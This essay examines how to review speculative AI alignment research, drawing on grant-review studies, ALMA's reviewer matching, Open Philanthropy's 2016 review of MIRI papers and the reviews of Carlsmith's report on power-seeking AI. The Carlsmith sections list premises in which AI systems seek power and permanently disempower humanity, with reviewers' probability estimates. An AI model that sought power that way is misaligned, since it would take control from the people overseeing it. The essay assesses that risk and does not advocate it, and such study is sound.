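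The result on novelty is more worrying for speculative work. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty by counting how many of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in the medical literature. Moving from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the expected score by 2.7 points. A little novelty raised scores, and most of the drop came from the most novel fifth of proposals. Nobody can assign novelty at random, and the researchers accept that very novel proposals may be worse on average. But they found no sign that the penalty was smaller among distant evaluators, so an editor can't rely on outsiders to protect an unusual argument.

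Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, looked for the same pattern in 1,450 ordinary reviews of 725 biomedical applications. The reviewers knew the applicants' names and rated their own expertise. The least expert reviewers were more generous than the most expert by 0.84 points on a five-point scale. This evidence is weaker because reviewers weren't randomly assigned and nearly all of them knew the area fairly well. Expertise also explained only 2–3% of the variation in scores.

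In Gallo and colleagues' data, pairs of more expert reviewers agreed about the top applications no more often than less expert pairs did. This doesn't fit easily with Boudreau and colleagues' indirect evidence that close experts are especially good at telling strong proposals apart, because two such experts should then agree more often about which ones to fund. Experts may notice more than other reviewers but still differ from each other in what they notice. An editor who replaces a generalist with a specialist may get a better report, but these figures give no reason to expect more agreement.

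### Better informed and more biased

Testing whether close experts judge better requires an independent measure of quality. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, had such a measure for applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area.

*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013, an earlier draft) presents a simple model of this trade-off. A committee wants to fund applications whose quality exceeds some bar $U$, and it relies on a reviewer's advice. The reviewer knows more about applications close to their own work but also gets a private benefit $B$ if the committee funds one. They recommend an unrelated application if they expect its quality to exceed $U$, and a related one if they expect its quality to exceed $U-B$. If $B$ is small, the committee should still take the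 advice, because the reviewer's knowledge helps more than the bias hurts. Above a certain level of $B$, the committee learns nothing useful from the recommendation.

A reviewer who knows the area improves the chances of good applicants and reduces those of poor ones, while a reviewer biased towards the area improves everyone's chances. To separate these effects, Li assembled almost 100,000 applications and counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Because being cited often is itself a sign of quality, Li compared applicants whom equal numbers of committee members had cited, but different numbers of *permanent* members, who have more influence than temporary ones. Li measured quality by citations to papers that applicants published on the application's subject soon after the review. Rejected applications could have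 such papers too, because researchers often apply with nearly finished work.

In Li's 2013 draft, each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about the same effect as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality. Close reviewers were also better at identifying good applications. Gallo and colleagues, citing a 2015 version, report that this improved the correlation between funding decisions and quality by 30%. Li writes in the published abstract that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li estimates that excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%.

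That is a small net gain, and measuring quality by citations may make insiders look like better judges than they are, because citations come largely from people in the same area as the applicant and the reviewer. If people in a research area overrate its work, they will both fund it and cite it, and some of their bias will look like knowledge. Li's draft quotes a guide in which one grant reviewer describes how specialists think on committees: "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science". A specialist who thinks this way may be excellent at following an argument about neurotoxicology but very bad at comparing its importance with that of other work.

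Li found that closeness helps applicants, while the other two studies found that it hurts them. Several differences in design could explain this.

| | Did reviewers know the applicant? | Verdict studied | Meaning of "close" | Effect of closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | No | Individual scores | Shared topic keywords | Lower scores |
| Gallo and colleagues | Yes | Individual scores | Reviewer's own rating | Lower scores |
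| Li | Yes | Committee decisions | Reviewer had cited applicant | More funding |

Anonymity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Gallo and colleagues' reviewers knew the names and were still harsher on close work. The meaning of "close" probably matters more. Reviewers usually find the work they cite useful, but not necessarily other work on the same topic. They could therefore be harsh on work in their specialty and kind to people they have learned from. Many of the available specialists in conceptual alignment both share an author's topic and cite that author, so it is hard to predict whether their scores would be harsher or kinder.

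### Matching reviewers to papers

Large venues now use software to find reviewers whose expertise closely matches each submission. ALMA, a radio telescope in Chile, is a recent and well-documented example. Each team that applies for observing time must name a member to rank ten other teams' proposals. *Enhancing Peer Review in Astronomy* (Carpenter, Corvillón and Shah, 2024) describes the system that has assigned these proposals since 2023.

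The software first sorts the vocabulary of past proposals into 50 topics and describes each proposal by a list of weights, $p$, one for each topic. A reviewer's list, $r$, is the average of the lists for their own proposals. The match between them is

$$S(p,r)=\frac{p\cdot r}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert},$$

which is 1 if the two have the same mix of topics and 0 if they have none in common. A second program then makes the assignments. Maximising the total match could leave a few unusual proposals with unqualified reviewers. The program instead starts with the proposals that are hardest to match, finds the best reviewers it can for them, and leaves the popular topics until last.

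Reviewers called themselves experts on 65% of their assignments in the first year, up from 45% the year before, and the share they knew little or nothing about fell from 10% to 5%. Corvillon, Carpenter and Shah report in *Optimizing Proposal Assignments in the Distributed Peer Review System* that the improvement continued in 2024.

It is much less clear that the reviews got better. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) describes a survey in which 228 reviewers rated other people's reviews without seeing who wrote them or how the writer had ranked the proposal. They rated 54% of reviews high quality, 36% adequate and 10% low. Reviewers who said they knew little about the topic received ratings similar to those of self-declared experts, and students did about as well as senior astronomers. Agreement between reviewers didn't visibly improve either. Two reviewers put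 the same two proposals in the same order 56–57% of the time, against 50% by chance, and this figure did not change abruptly over the years in which the matching improved.

Raters in the survey judged whether a review was clear, specific and constructive, but a review can be all three and still miss the decisive flaw. ALMA's non-experts were also mostly astronomers or astronomy students, who could follow much of the argument in a proposal outside their specialty. The results suggest that moderate mismatch within one discipline does little visible harm to the reviews, but they aren't evidence about larger mismatches, such as a logician reviewing a paper about neural networks.

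Matching reviewers closely to proposals also has drawbacks. Reviewers declared conflicts of interest on 2.4% of assignments after the change, up from 1.4%, mostly because proposals were too similar to their own. Specialists who see only proposals in their own area are also less able to compare that area with others. Carpenter and colleagues calculate that random assignment would have made the final ranking 14% less uncertain if all reviewers were equally expert. For some niche subjects, ALMA limited how many proposals on the same topic one reviewer could receive, so that the same small group would not judge all of them.

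This kind of matching would work badly for papers that combine disciplines. Suppose that a paper is 60% decision theory and 40% about how networks train. A pure decision theorist matches it at

$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{0.6^2+0.4^2}} \approx 0.83,$$

and a pure specialist in training at 0.55. A program that adds up the scores will prefer two decision theorists to one reviewer of each kind, and nobody will check the other 40%. With ten reviewers per proposal, ALMA can probably tolerate some of this, but a journal with two or three can't. Its editor would do better to list what the paper requires and make sure that somebody covers each item. The rule of serving the hardest papers first is worth copying, even by an editor who knows every reviewer personally and needs no software.

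### Testing reviewers instead of checking credentials

When there are too few experts, a venue can also train new reviewers. Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, tried this at ICML, another major machine-learning conference. They asked students and recent graduates, almost all from five leading American universities, to each review one of 19 unpublished papers. They asked each paper's authors to rate the reviews they received, and members of the research team or an outside expert also read them. Of the 134 people who finished, they invited the 52 who had written the best reviews to review for the conference. These 52 got a senior contact, examples and reminders. The mentoring took about half as much work in total as one senior reviewer's job at the conference.

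Senior reviewers, who didn't know which reviewers were novices, later rated the reviews from 1 to 3. The novices averaged 2.26 and the main pool 2.08. Even the experienced reviewers the conference had invited averaged only 2.11. The novices also wrote longer reviews and more often revised them after authors replied.

The comparison favours the novices in some ways. They had three papers each, while the main pool averaged 5.4, and their papers were closer to their interests. The novices were both selected and mentored, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these helped. Raters may also have favoured longer reviews. An editor should worry that the novices were as confident in their reviews as the main pool, despite rating their own expertise lower.

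In this small and rather uniform group, the usual credentials barely predicted who wrote a good review. Of the people who finished the test, 36% had reviewed before and 13% met ICML's requirements for volunteers. Of those who passed, the figures were 37% and 12%. Conceptual alignment could use the same method to find, say, philosophy students who are good at spotting missing premises. The experiment didn't test whether a novice can judge the importance of an alignment paper.

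### Insiders and outsiders

Insiders know the vocabulary, the earlier versions of an argument and the replies to obvious objections. In a small field, they may also share the field's assumptions and have an interest in its success. Someone who has spent ten years on a problem will find it hard to report that the problem isn't real. Outsiders have no such stake but may spend the whole review on a side issue.

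Li's estimate slightly favours insiders, but it may not carry over to conceptual alignment, for two reasons. First, biomedical researchers eventually test many of their ideas in a laboratory, so a mistake shared by a whole area has some chance of being discovered. Speculative alignment claims have no comparable test yet. Second, the National Institutes of Health could draw on reviewers who knew the broad subject but had never cited the applicant. In conceptual alignment, one paper's acknowledgements can name many of the obvious reviewers, so an editor who excludes everyone with a connection may have nobody left who understands the work.

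In Boudreau and colleagues' study, evaluators whose expertise was far from a proposal's topic scored it more generously than those whose expertise was close. This doesn't settle the fear that outsiders will dismiss alignment research they don't understand, because the evaluators were medical researchers scoring proposals by their likely effect on patients, a goal they all shared. A machine-learning researcher who thinks worries about deceptive AI are fantasy doesn't share the goal of a paper on deceptive alignment, and may give it a low score for that reason alone.

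Letting the two kinds of reviewer see each other's scores may not solve the problem. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments in which 369 evaluators of 97 proposed projects saw other people's scores and could change their own. Whether the other people worked in a similar area had no measurable effect on whether evaluators changed their scores. But evaluators lowered their scores after seeing critical ones more readily than they raised them after seeing favourable ones. An outsider's mistaken objection could therefore lower an insider's score.

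An editor can avoid some of this by asking each reviewer only what they can answer well. The logician can say whether the conclusion follows if the premises are true. The machine-learning researcher can say whether a premise about training fits what people know about it. The insider can say what is new and which objections already have replies. The only question to ask all three, separately, is how important the work is, because none of them is clearly the expert on that.

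### Who certifies the experts?

Editors usually find insiders by asking other insiders. ALMA's software similarly treats people as experts on a topic because they have submitted proposals about it. This is fairly harmless in astronomy, because telescope data can prove the experts wrong. A speculative field may have no such check. If its members share a false premise, they will still recognise one another as experts, and a critic who rejects the premise will have no record of work in the field and so won't qualify to review it.

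The circularity doesn't affect all three abilities equally. Mathematicians and philosophers already certify people who can follow an argument, independently of alignment researchers. Only insiders can judge who knows the field's literature, but this does little harm because people can know a literature well without believing it. The circularity mostly affects judgments of importance, because the people who chose to work on a problem already think it matters, and they then decide whose opinion of its importance counts.

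One possible solution is to trust people with a good track record, but for speculative claims that record mostly doesn't exist yet. Some researchers have made predictions about nearer systems that experiments have since tested. These are some evidence of good judgment, but people who are right about present systems may still be wrong about much more capable ones. Publications and citations are a poor substitute, because they come from the same community. A record of *reviewing* well is easier to get, but somebody has to grade the reviews, and the obvious graders have their own biases. When ALMA asked applicants to rate the comments they received, the applicants preferred comments that came with good rankings. Stelmakh and colleagues reduced this problem by removing the scores and using papers for which nothing was at stake. An editor could also give candidates an argument with a known error,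 such as a miscalculated probability or a deleted premise, so that anyone can check whether they found it. This tests the first ability well but doesn't test the third.

Respected researchers in neighbouring disciplines, such as decision theory, have reputations that don't depend on agreeing with alignment researchers. But their disciplines have their own views about what matters, and a machine-learning reviewer who cares only about benchmark scores has replaced one community's assumptions with another's. Boudreau and colleagues' results also suggest that even accomplished people from nearby areas miss faults that a specialist would see. Outside reviewers are probably most useful when they work alongside an alignment researcher and have a narrow question to answer.

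The last proposal is to test whether prospective reviewers can state the opposing case so well that its supporters accept it as their own, which is sometimes called an ideological Turing test. Sceptics would have to explain why anyone worries about deceptive alignment, and insiders why many competent people don't. Opponents would grade the answers, so insiders couldn't pass simply by agreeing with their field. The test would exclude critics who haven't understood the argument and believers who have never taken an objection seriously. None of the experiments above chose reviewers this way, so the effect on reviewers' reports is unknown. The test also rewards fluency, and a reviewer who describes both sides perfectly can still have poor judgment about which is right. Opponents could also unfairly reject every summary that makes their position look weak, so an editor would need to read the failed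 attempts as well as the marks.

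## Two commissioned reviews of conceptual alignment work

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of alignment research, faced many of these difficulties in 2016 when deciding how much money to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, a nonprofit outside mainstream academia, does "agent foundations" research, which is the mathematical study of what would count as good reasoning and decision-making in an advanced AI system. Open Philanthropy thought few people were clearly qualified to assess this work, so it recruited its own reviewers and published many of their reviews. In 2021 it did much the same for a long argument about AI risk by Joe Carlsmith, one of its analysts. MIRI and Carlsmith both replied publicly.

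### The papers and the reviewers

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months. One was *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* by Fallenstein and Kumar. It addresses a problem that arises when a program must prove that a new version of itself is safe before installing it. Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that a sufficiently strong, consistent logical system can't prove its own consistency, so the program can't fully justify trusting proofs from a successor as strong as itself. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software in which a system can trust a slightly weaker copy of itself, which can trust a slightly weaker one, and so on to any chosen depth.

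The other four results concerned logical uncertainty. For example, nobody knows the 10<sup>100</sup>th decimal digit of π. It seems sensible to give a probability of about 1/10 that it is 7, but standard probability theory allows only 0 or 1, because the digit follows from the definition of π. *Inductive Coherence* gave a method whose probabilities respect logical relations between claims. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* gave one that learns from patterns in past answers, even if the answers take longer and longer to arrive. *Optimal Predictors* was an unfinished draft. The last result, "logical induction", combined the advantages of the first two methods, but MIRI had not yet written it up.

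Open Philanthropy had each of the four written papers read by two of its four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei). It also recruited eight outside reviewers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student, although the numbers it lists for each paper add up to only seven. Three papers got two outside reviewers each. *Proof-Producing Reflection* got only one, because Open Philanthropy had particular trouble finding anyone with the right background.

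The groups answered different questions. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, explained the plan in an email that appears in Soares (2016), *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. The outsiders would say whether the arguments were reasonable, how new the results were, how hard they were to get, and whether they improved understanding of reasoning when there isn't time to deduce everything. They would not have to assess AI risk. The advisers would say how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda, whatever the agenda's merits, and then how much further work of this kind would help with AI risk. The previous section recommends a similar division of labour.

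Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. Everyone on Open Philanthropy's side then met for a day to compare impressions.

Conflicts of interest affected which papers the reviewers saw. Christiano had worked with MIRI, and Open Philanthropy wanted to avoid papers he might have contributed to. It also asked for work by newer staff, to learn what an extra researcher would add. Both requests were reasonable, but they meant that the reviewers did not see the work that academics would consider MIRI's best. According to Soares, who ran MIRI, the institute had offered a paper on the "grain of truth" problem in game theory, but Open Philanthropy left it out. He thought there was at least a 40% chance that outside reviewers would call it good.

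### What MIRI expected and what the reviewers wrote

Before sending out the papers, Beckstead asked MIRI to predict the results. Soares gave probabilities that an outside reviewer would find each paper "bad", "meh" or "good", and warned that these estimates were rough. None of the reviewers used those labels, so comparing the forecasts with the reviews takes some interpretation.

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | Outside reviewers' opinions |
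|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection* | 25% | 65% | 10% | One review, clearly favourable |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two reviews, both unexcited |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two reviews, both unfavourable |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Not published; reviews "very mixed" |

Soares was roughly right about *Inductive Coherence*. He expected most reviewers to say that the mathematics was correct but that they couldn't see what it was for. One reviewer wrote almost exactly that, and the other was "not extremely impressed" but acknowledged that others might feel differently. He was also right that reviewers of *Asymptotic Convergence* would ask why it ignored standard tools. He was most wrong about *Proof-Producing Reflection*. He gave a favourable review a 10% chance, but the paper's reviewer called the work "an important milestone"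 and estimated that only about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately.

Soares thought the advisers were more likely to see progress on MIRI's own terms than to think that the progress mattered. For *Proof-Producing Reflection*, he gave a 50% chance that they would rate it "good" on MIRI's terms and a 15% chance that they would rate it "good" for AI risk. The two published adviser reviews fit this pattern. One called the paper a meaningful step forward if the problem was real, and the other said it was the most impressive MIRI work they had seen. Neither expected the problem to matter much for practical AI systems.

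Both advisers also said they weren't well qualified to judge the paper's technical merit. The one outsider who could judge it specialized in a subject that, by the reviewer's own account, even committed users of the relevant software generally avoid. That reviewer also urged further support for the research. One review isn't enough to tell whether this recommendation reflects good judgment or the reviewer's enthusiasm at seeing work in a neglected specialty.

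### The strongest criticisms

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains five outside reviews and four by advisers. The most serious technical criticism concerned *Asymptotic Convergence*, where one outside reviewer found several gaps in the proof of the main theorem. One step, for example, used a random quantity in an inequality that holds only for a fixed number. The reviewer suspected that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort. Soares had said he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called the result incorrect. After the review, he conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and a co-author, Jessica Taylor, posted clarifications.

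The same reviewer thought the whole approach might defeat its own purpose. People need a theory of logical uncertainty because their computing power is limited, but the paper's method assumed it was unlimited.

A reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* made the related criticism that the method only guarantees sensible probabilities eventually, so someone who has to act after a short time has no assurance that the current figure is near its final value. The method is also extremely slow, and the reviewer couldn't see why its defining properties were the right ones to want. An adviser went further, arguing that the definition might miss what matters for safety. A system could satisfy it and still assign certainty to something it had not proved, as long as more computation would eventually correct the mistake, and a system that failed to detect patterns could be safe if it accurately estimated its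 own uncertainty.

Soares replied that MIRI wasn't looking for practical algorithms yet. The best existing theories of ideal prediction can't run on any computer, so even a method too slow to use was progress. This answers the complaint about speed, but it doesn't show that a useful theory of finite reasoning will follow.

The two outside reviewers of *Asymptotic Convergence* reached similar verdicts but contradicted each other on the facts. One listed nine earlier papers and theses on learning from delayed answers and said that some of those results already allowed unlimited delays, while the other knew of no other paper that considered unlimited delays. One thought an expert would need a couple of weeks to reproduce the results and a month or two to write a correct proof, while the other thought a competent graduate student could derive the results in a day or two. The reviews would score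 well on an agreement statistic, so an editor would have to read both to notice that at least one reviewer was wrong about the literature.

Another exchange shows the value of a specific objection, because anyone who knows the mathematics can check who is right. The reviewer who found the gaps asked why MIRI hadn't used a standard algorithm that gives more weight to forecasters who have done well so far. Soares answered that the paper included an example to show this algorithm failing, because it would follow whichever forecaster the latest coin toss had happened to favour.

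### The verdict and MIRI's reply

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress". It also tentatively concluded that MIRI's agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it might fund. Its advisers likened the reviewed output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

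Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, about a third of the yearly amount it would have given to support maximum growth. It did so partly because it was unsure of its own assessment. Christiano had thought about these problems longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work, and Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem better than the other advisers. His past work with MIRI could also explain his optimism. Li found the same mixture of knowledge and bias among grant reviewers. Open Philanthropy also gave the grant to recognise MIRI's early work in drawing attention to alignment and the time its staff had spent on the review.

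MIRI (2016) called the criticisms reasonable on the whole but remained more confident in the papers than the reviewers were. Soares agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was very interesting alone. He thought the discovery was that the simple way of respecting logic and the simple way of learning from patterns didn't fit together. Trying to reconcile them had led to logical induction. A reviewer with only one of the papers could not have seen this. Reviewers may often miss the value of conceptual work because researchers publish it in pieces and may not know what the pieces are for until later.

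MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, unless they had time for a long exchange with its researchers. If that is true, bad reviews are weak evidence against the work. Suppose that *Inductive Coherence* was good work and that Soares was right to give each reviewer an 80% chance of finding it "bad" or "meh". Even if reviewers *always* say that about poor work, the likelihood ratio for one such review is

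$$\frac{P(\text{unfavourable}\mid\text{good work})}{P(\text{unfavourable}\mid\text{poor work})}=\frac{0.80}{1}=0.80.$$

One unfavourable review should therefore lower the odds that the work is good by at most a fifth, a factor of 0.80. For *Asymptotic Convergence*, the factor is 0.92. If the four reviews of the two papers were independent, together they would multiply the odds by $0.80^2\times0.92^2\approx0.54$, which would move someone who began at 50% to about 35%. On MIRI's assumptions, these four reviews could not have counted heavily against the work, whatever its quality.

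But those assumptions came from MIRI, and anyone whose work gets bad reviews can say that the reviewers don't understand it. Gregory Lewis made this point in the comments on MIRI's 2016 post *MIRI update and fundraising case*. He found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing, since two of the people involved had worked with MIRI before and one had spent 100 hours on the question. He wrote that if even they couldn't see the value, MIRI began to look "more like a mystical tradition than a research group".

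The favourable review of *Proof-Producing Reflection* supports Lewis here. Soares expected most outsiders not to understand the paper, partly because it barely mentioned AI. Yet an outsider with the right background understood it, admired it and pointed out what was missing, without a long exchange with MIRI. This suggests that outsiders can recognise technical merit in this kind of work when their background suits it. Nobody asked the reviewer about the paper's importance for alignment, so the review doesn't show whether outsiders can recognise that too.

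Soares accepted some of the blame. In the same discussion, he said he had warned Open Philanthropy that the papers would provide little evidence about MIRI's output. He said its staff thought he meant only that the *outside* reviews would provide little. He had also answered Dewey's questions badly until late in the process. Halfway through, Dewey wrote a summary of his understanding so far, which revealed many points on which they had misunderstood each other. A reviewer of a difficult conceptual paper could send the author such a summary in the first week, before writing any criticism.

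### One favourable review in 2017

Logical induction, the strongest of the five results, got the least review in 2016. It was confidential and not yet written up, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, after hearing it presented. The next year a machine-learning researcher gave Open Philanthropy a very positive review of it. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the previous annual rate.

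Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer but gave three qualifications: an interest in AI safety, a rating of "outstanding" from at least one close adviser, and a similar reputation in machine learning generally. It had previously found nobody with these qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical research as this reviewer. MIRI quoted this passage in its announcement, *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), as a sign that its funder now had a higher opinion of its work. Lewis lost a bet that no such change would happen.

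The review was one reason for the larger grant. Another was that Open Philanthropy had by then made other grants in the field, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. It said it wouldn't generally give a lab this much money because of one such review. Its own advisers' opinions still left it sceptical on balance, but it had become more confident that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

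It can make sense for a funder to act on one expert's enthusiasm. If most long-shot projects fail and a few matter enormously, the average opinion is a poor guide, and one well-informed enthusiast may be the best sign that a project is worth backing. A journal that certifies arguments as sound can't use this standard, because its readers will take publication to mean more than that one excellent reviewer loved the paper.

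There is also a selection problem. Suppose that any given expert has a 10% chance of loving a mediocre piece of work. A funder who asks twelve of them has a chance of

$$1-0.9^{12}\approx0.72$$

of finding at least one enthusiast. The single review is therefore much stronger evidence if the funder asked one person than if it kept asking until somebody said yes. Logical induction was a new and more ambitious result, so the 2017 review was not simply another attempt at the 2016 papers. But a reader can't work out how much it should count without knowing how many people Open Philanthropy consulted. Its account gives the reviewer's credentials and none of the reviewer's arguments, so readers had to take the judgment on trust. In 2016 they could read the objections and check some for themselves.

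Open Philanthropy set the amount of a later grant, about $2.65 million over two years, by combining the judgments of a committee. Averaging reduces each reviewer's influence, even when only one of them has understood the work.

These grants don't settle whether the reviewers of 2016 were right, because a larger grant shows that a funder changed its mind, and the funder's opinion is also in dispute. Nobody has yet shown whether agent foundations research was necessary for building safe AI. The case gives good evidence about particular errors and misunderstandings, but very little about whether outside experts can judge the importance of such work.

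### Splitting an argument into premises

Carlsmith's report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, has a form that makes disagreement easier to locate. He divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070:

- **Timelines:** people will be able to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as science or persuasion, and that make plans using an accurate picture of how power works.
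- **Incentives:** people will have strong reasons to build and use them.
- **Alignment difficulty:** it will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
- **High-impact failures:** some systems in use will seek power in ways that do at least a trillion dollars of damage.
- **Disempowerment:** this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control.
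- **Catastrophe:** that loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the probability of the whole chain. Carlsmith's figures were

$$0.65\times0.80\times0.40\times0.65\times0.40\times0.95\approx0.05.$$

Open Philanthropy sent reviewers a form that asked for a summary of the argument, objections and a probability for each premise. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains twelve of the reviews, Carlsmith's replies and a table of the estimates. An economist also reviewed the report but declined to make the review public in this format. Later the forecasting company Good Judgment put nearly the same questions to 21 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events. The superforecasters' row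 below gives their combined medians from May 2023.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | – | – | – | – | >77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
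| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| *Carlsmith* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| *Superforecasters* | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
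| Anonymous 2 | >99% | 50% | – | >80% | ≪1% | ≪0.1% | <0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Soares, now on the other side of the process, regrouped the later premises and gave 95% to each of two broader ones.

### Where the reviewers part

The highest overall estimate is more than three million times the lowest. The median of the twelve is just under 3%, so someone who saw only that number and Carlsmith's 5% might think the two roughly agree.

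Thorstad's estimates account for much of the extreme range, mainly because of his answer on alignment difficulty. He gave it 0.1%, while the other reviewers who answered gave between 15% and 80%. He doubted that most goals would give an AI system a reason to seek power. Estimates for disempowerment varied almost as much, from 0.5% to 95%. Those for timelines ranged from 10% to over 99%, and those for high-impact failures from 10% to 95%. Incentives contributed least to the range, since everyone who gave a figure except Thorstad put it between 50% and 90%.

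The differences among the reviewers other than Thorstad come from several premises. Eight of them gave figures for all six premises. On a logarithmic scale, alignment difficulty accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the product of their six figures, and disempowerment for another quarter. Timelines contribute a fifth, high-impact failures about a sixth, catastrophe a tenth, and incentives almost nothing.

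Small disagreements about individual premises can also multiply into a large one about the overall probability. Lifland's overall figure of 30% is six times Carlsmith's 5%. Lifland gave the same probabilities as Carlsmith for timelines and catastrophe, and his other four were higher by factors of 1.1, 1.9, 1.4 and 2. The gap may therefore come from several small disagreements rather than a single deep one.

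Reviewers can also reach the same overall estimate for different reasons. Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both ended at 2%. Wallace doubted that anyone would build such systems by 2070 (10%), but thought high-impact failures were nearly certain if the earlier premises held (95%). The anonymous reviewer thought people would very probably build them (90%), but gave serious failures only a 10% chance, expecting warning signs and corrections to prevent them. A journal that asked only for an overall score would not record this disagreement.

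The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. They expected people to build these systems and have trouble aligning them, but to stop the problems before they grew out of control. An author with this review would know where to add an argument.

### Problems with the format

Several reviewers thought that splitting the argument into premises pushed estimates down. Six premises at 80% each multiply to 26%, so a person who is reluctant to go above 80% on anything can't reach a high total. People may also forget to assume the earlier premises when estimating later ones. If AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts, people are probably bad at controlling them, and the chance of disempowerment should be higher than it looks today. Critics call these mistakes the "multiple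 stage fallacy". A catastrophe could also happen in a way the premises leave out. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares praised the report as clear and well-reasoned but thought 5% was "much too low".

The table gives some support to the worry. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Either he didn't fully assume the earlier premises when judging the later ones, or he was counting catastrophes that don't fit the premises. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, while their direct estimate was 1%. That gap is harder to interpret, because multiplying a group's medians doesn't generally give the median of its members' products.

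In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied that refusing to split a claim has the opposite danger, because people may overlook how many things have to be true at once. He added an appendix that uses fewer premises and includes versions stating what would have to go *right*. This is a sensible check, because if a reviewer's answer changes a lot when the same argument has three steps instead of six, the numbers reflect the argument's form as much as the reviewer's beliefs.

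A deeper problem is that reviewers may be attaching numbers to different claims. In his answers to the *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel gave disempowerment 30% but wrote that he didn't have "a great grip" on the central hypothesis. He asked whether it would count if computer copies of human minds came to run the world. Carlsmith answered that this depended partly on whether the copies are human and whether people had intended the change. According to a caution in the table of estimates, the second anonymous reviewer may have misread the catastrophe premise. One superforecaster gave two sets of figures for two meanings of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them. Some of the spread therefore comes from differences in definition, and readers can tell how much only from the written comments.

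The answers on the form were also meant to be "rough subjective probabilities", so small differences between them mean little. Thorstad's 0.00002% looks precise only because it is the product of several very low guessed probabilities.

### How much the estimates can show

Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith and chose the first reviewers, so the range of their answers does not show what experts in general believe. Many already knew the subject or Carlsmith. Garfinkel had read earlier drafts and talked to Carlsmith, and said he would otherwise have changed his mind more. The reviews also come from different times. Aschenbrenner (2021) dated his answers August 2021, while Carlsmith added Lifland's review in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023. Timeline estimates made two years apart may differ because AI had changed.

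The superforecasters were a separate group with a record of accurate predictions, though mostly about much nearer events. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), Carlsmith said their lower estimate had made him only somewhat more sceptical of his own view, and their written arguments hadn't moved him much. He also thought the last premise, whether losing control would be a catastrophe, was largely an ethical question on which forecasters have no special authority. His position is defensible, but it shows that an author can largely disregard a commissioned review when nothing will settle the matter soon. By then, Carlsmith had raised his own estimate to over 10%, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report.

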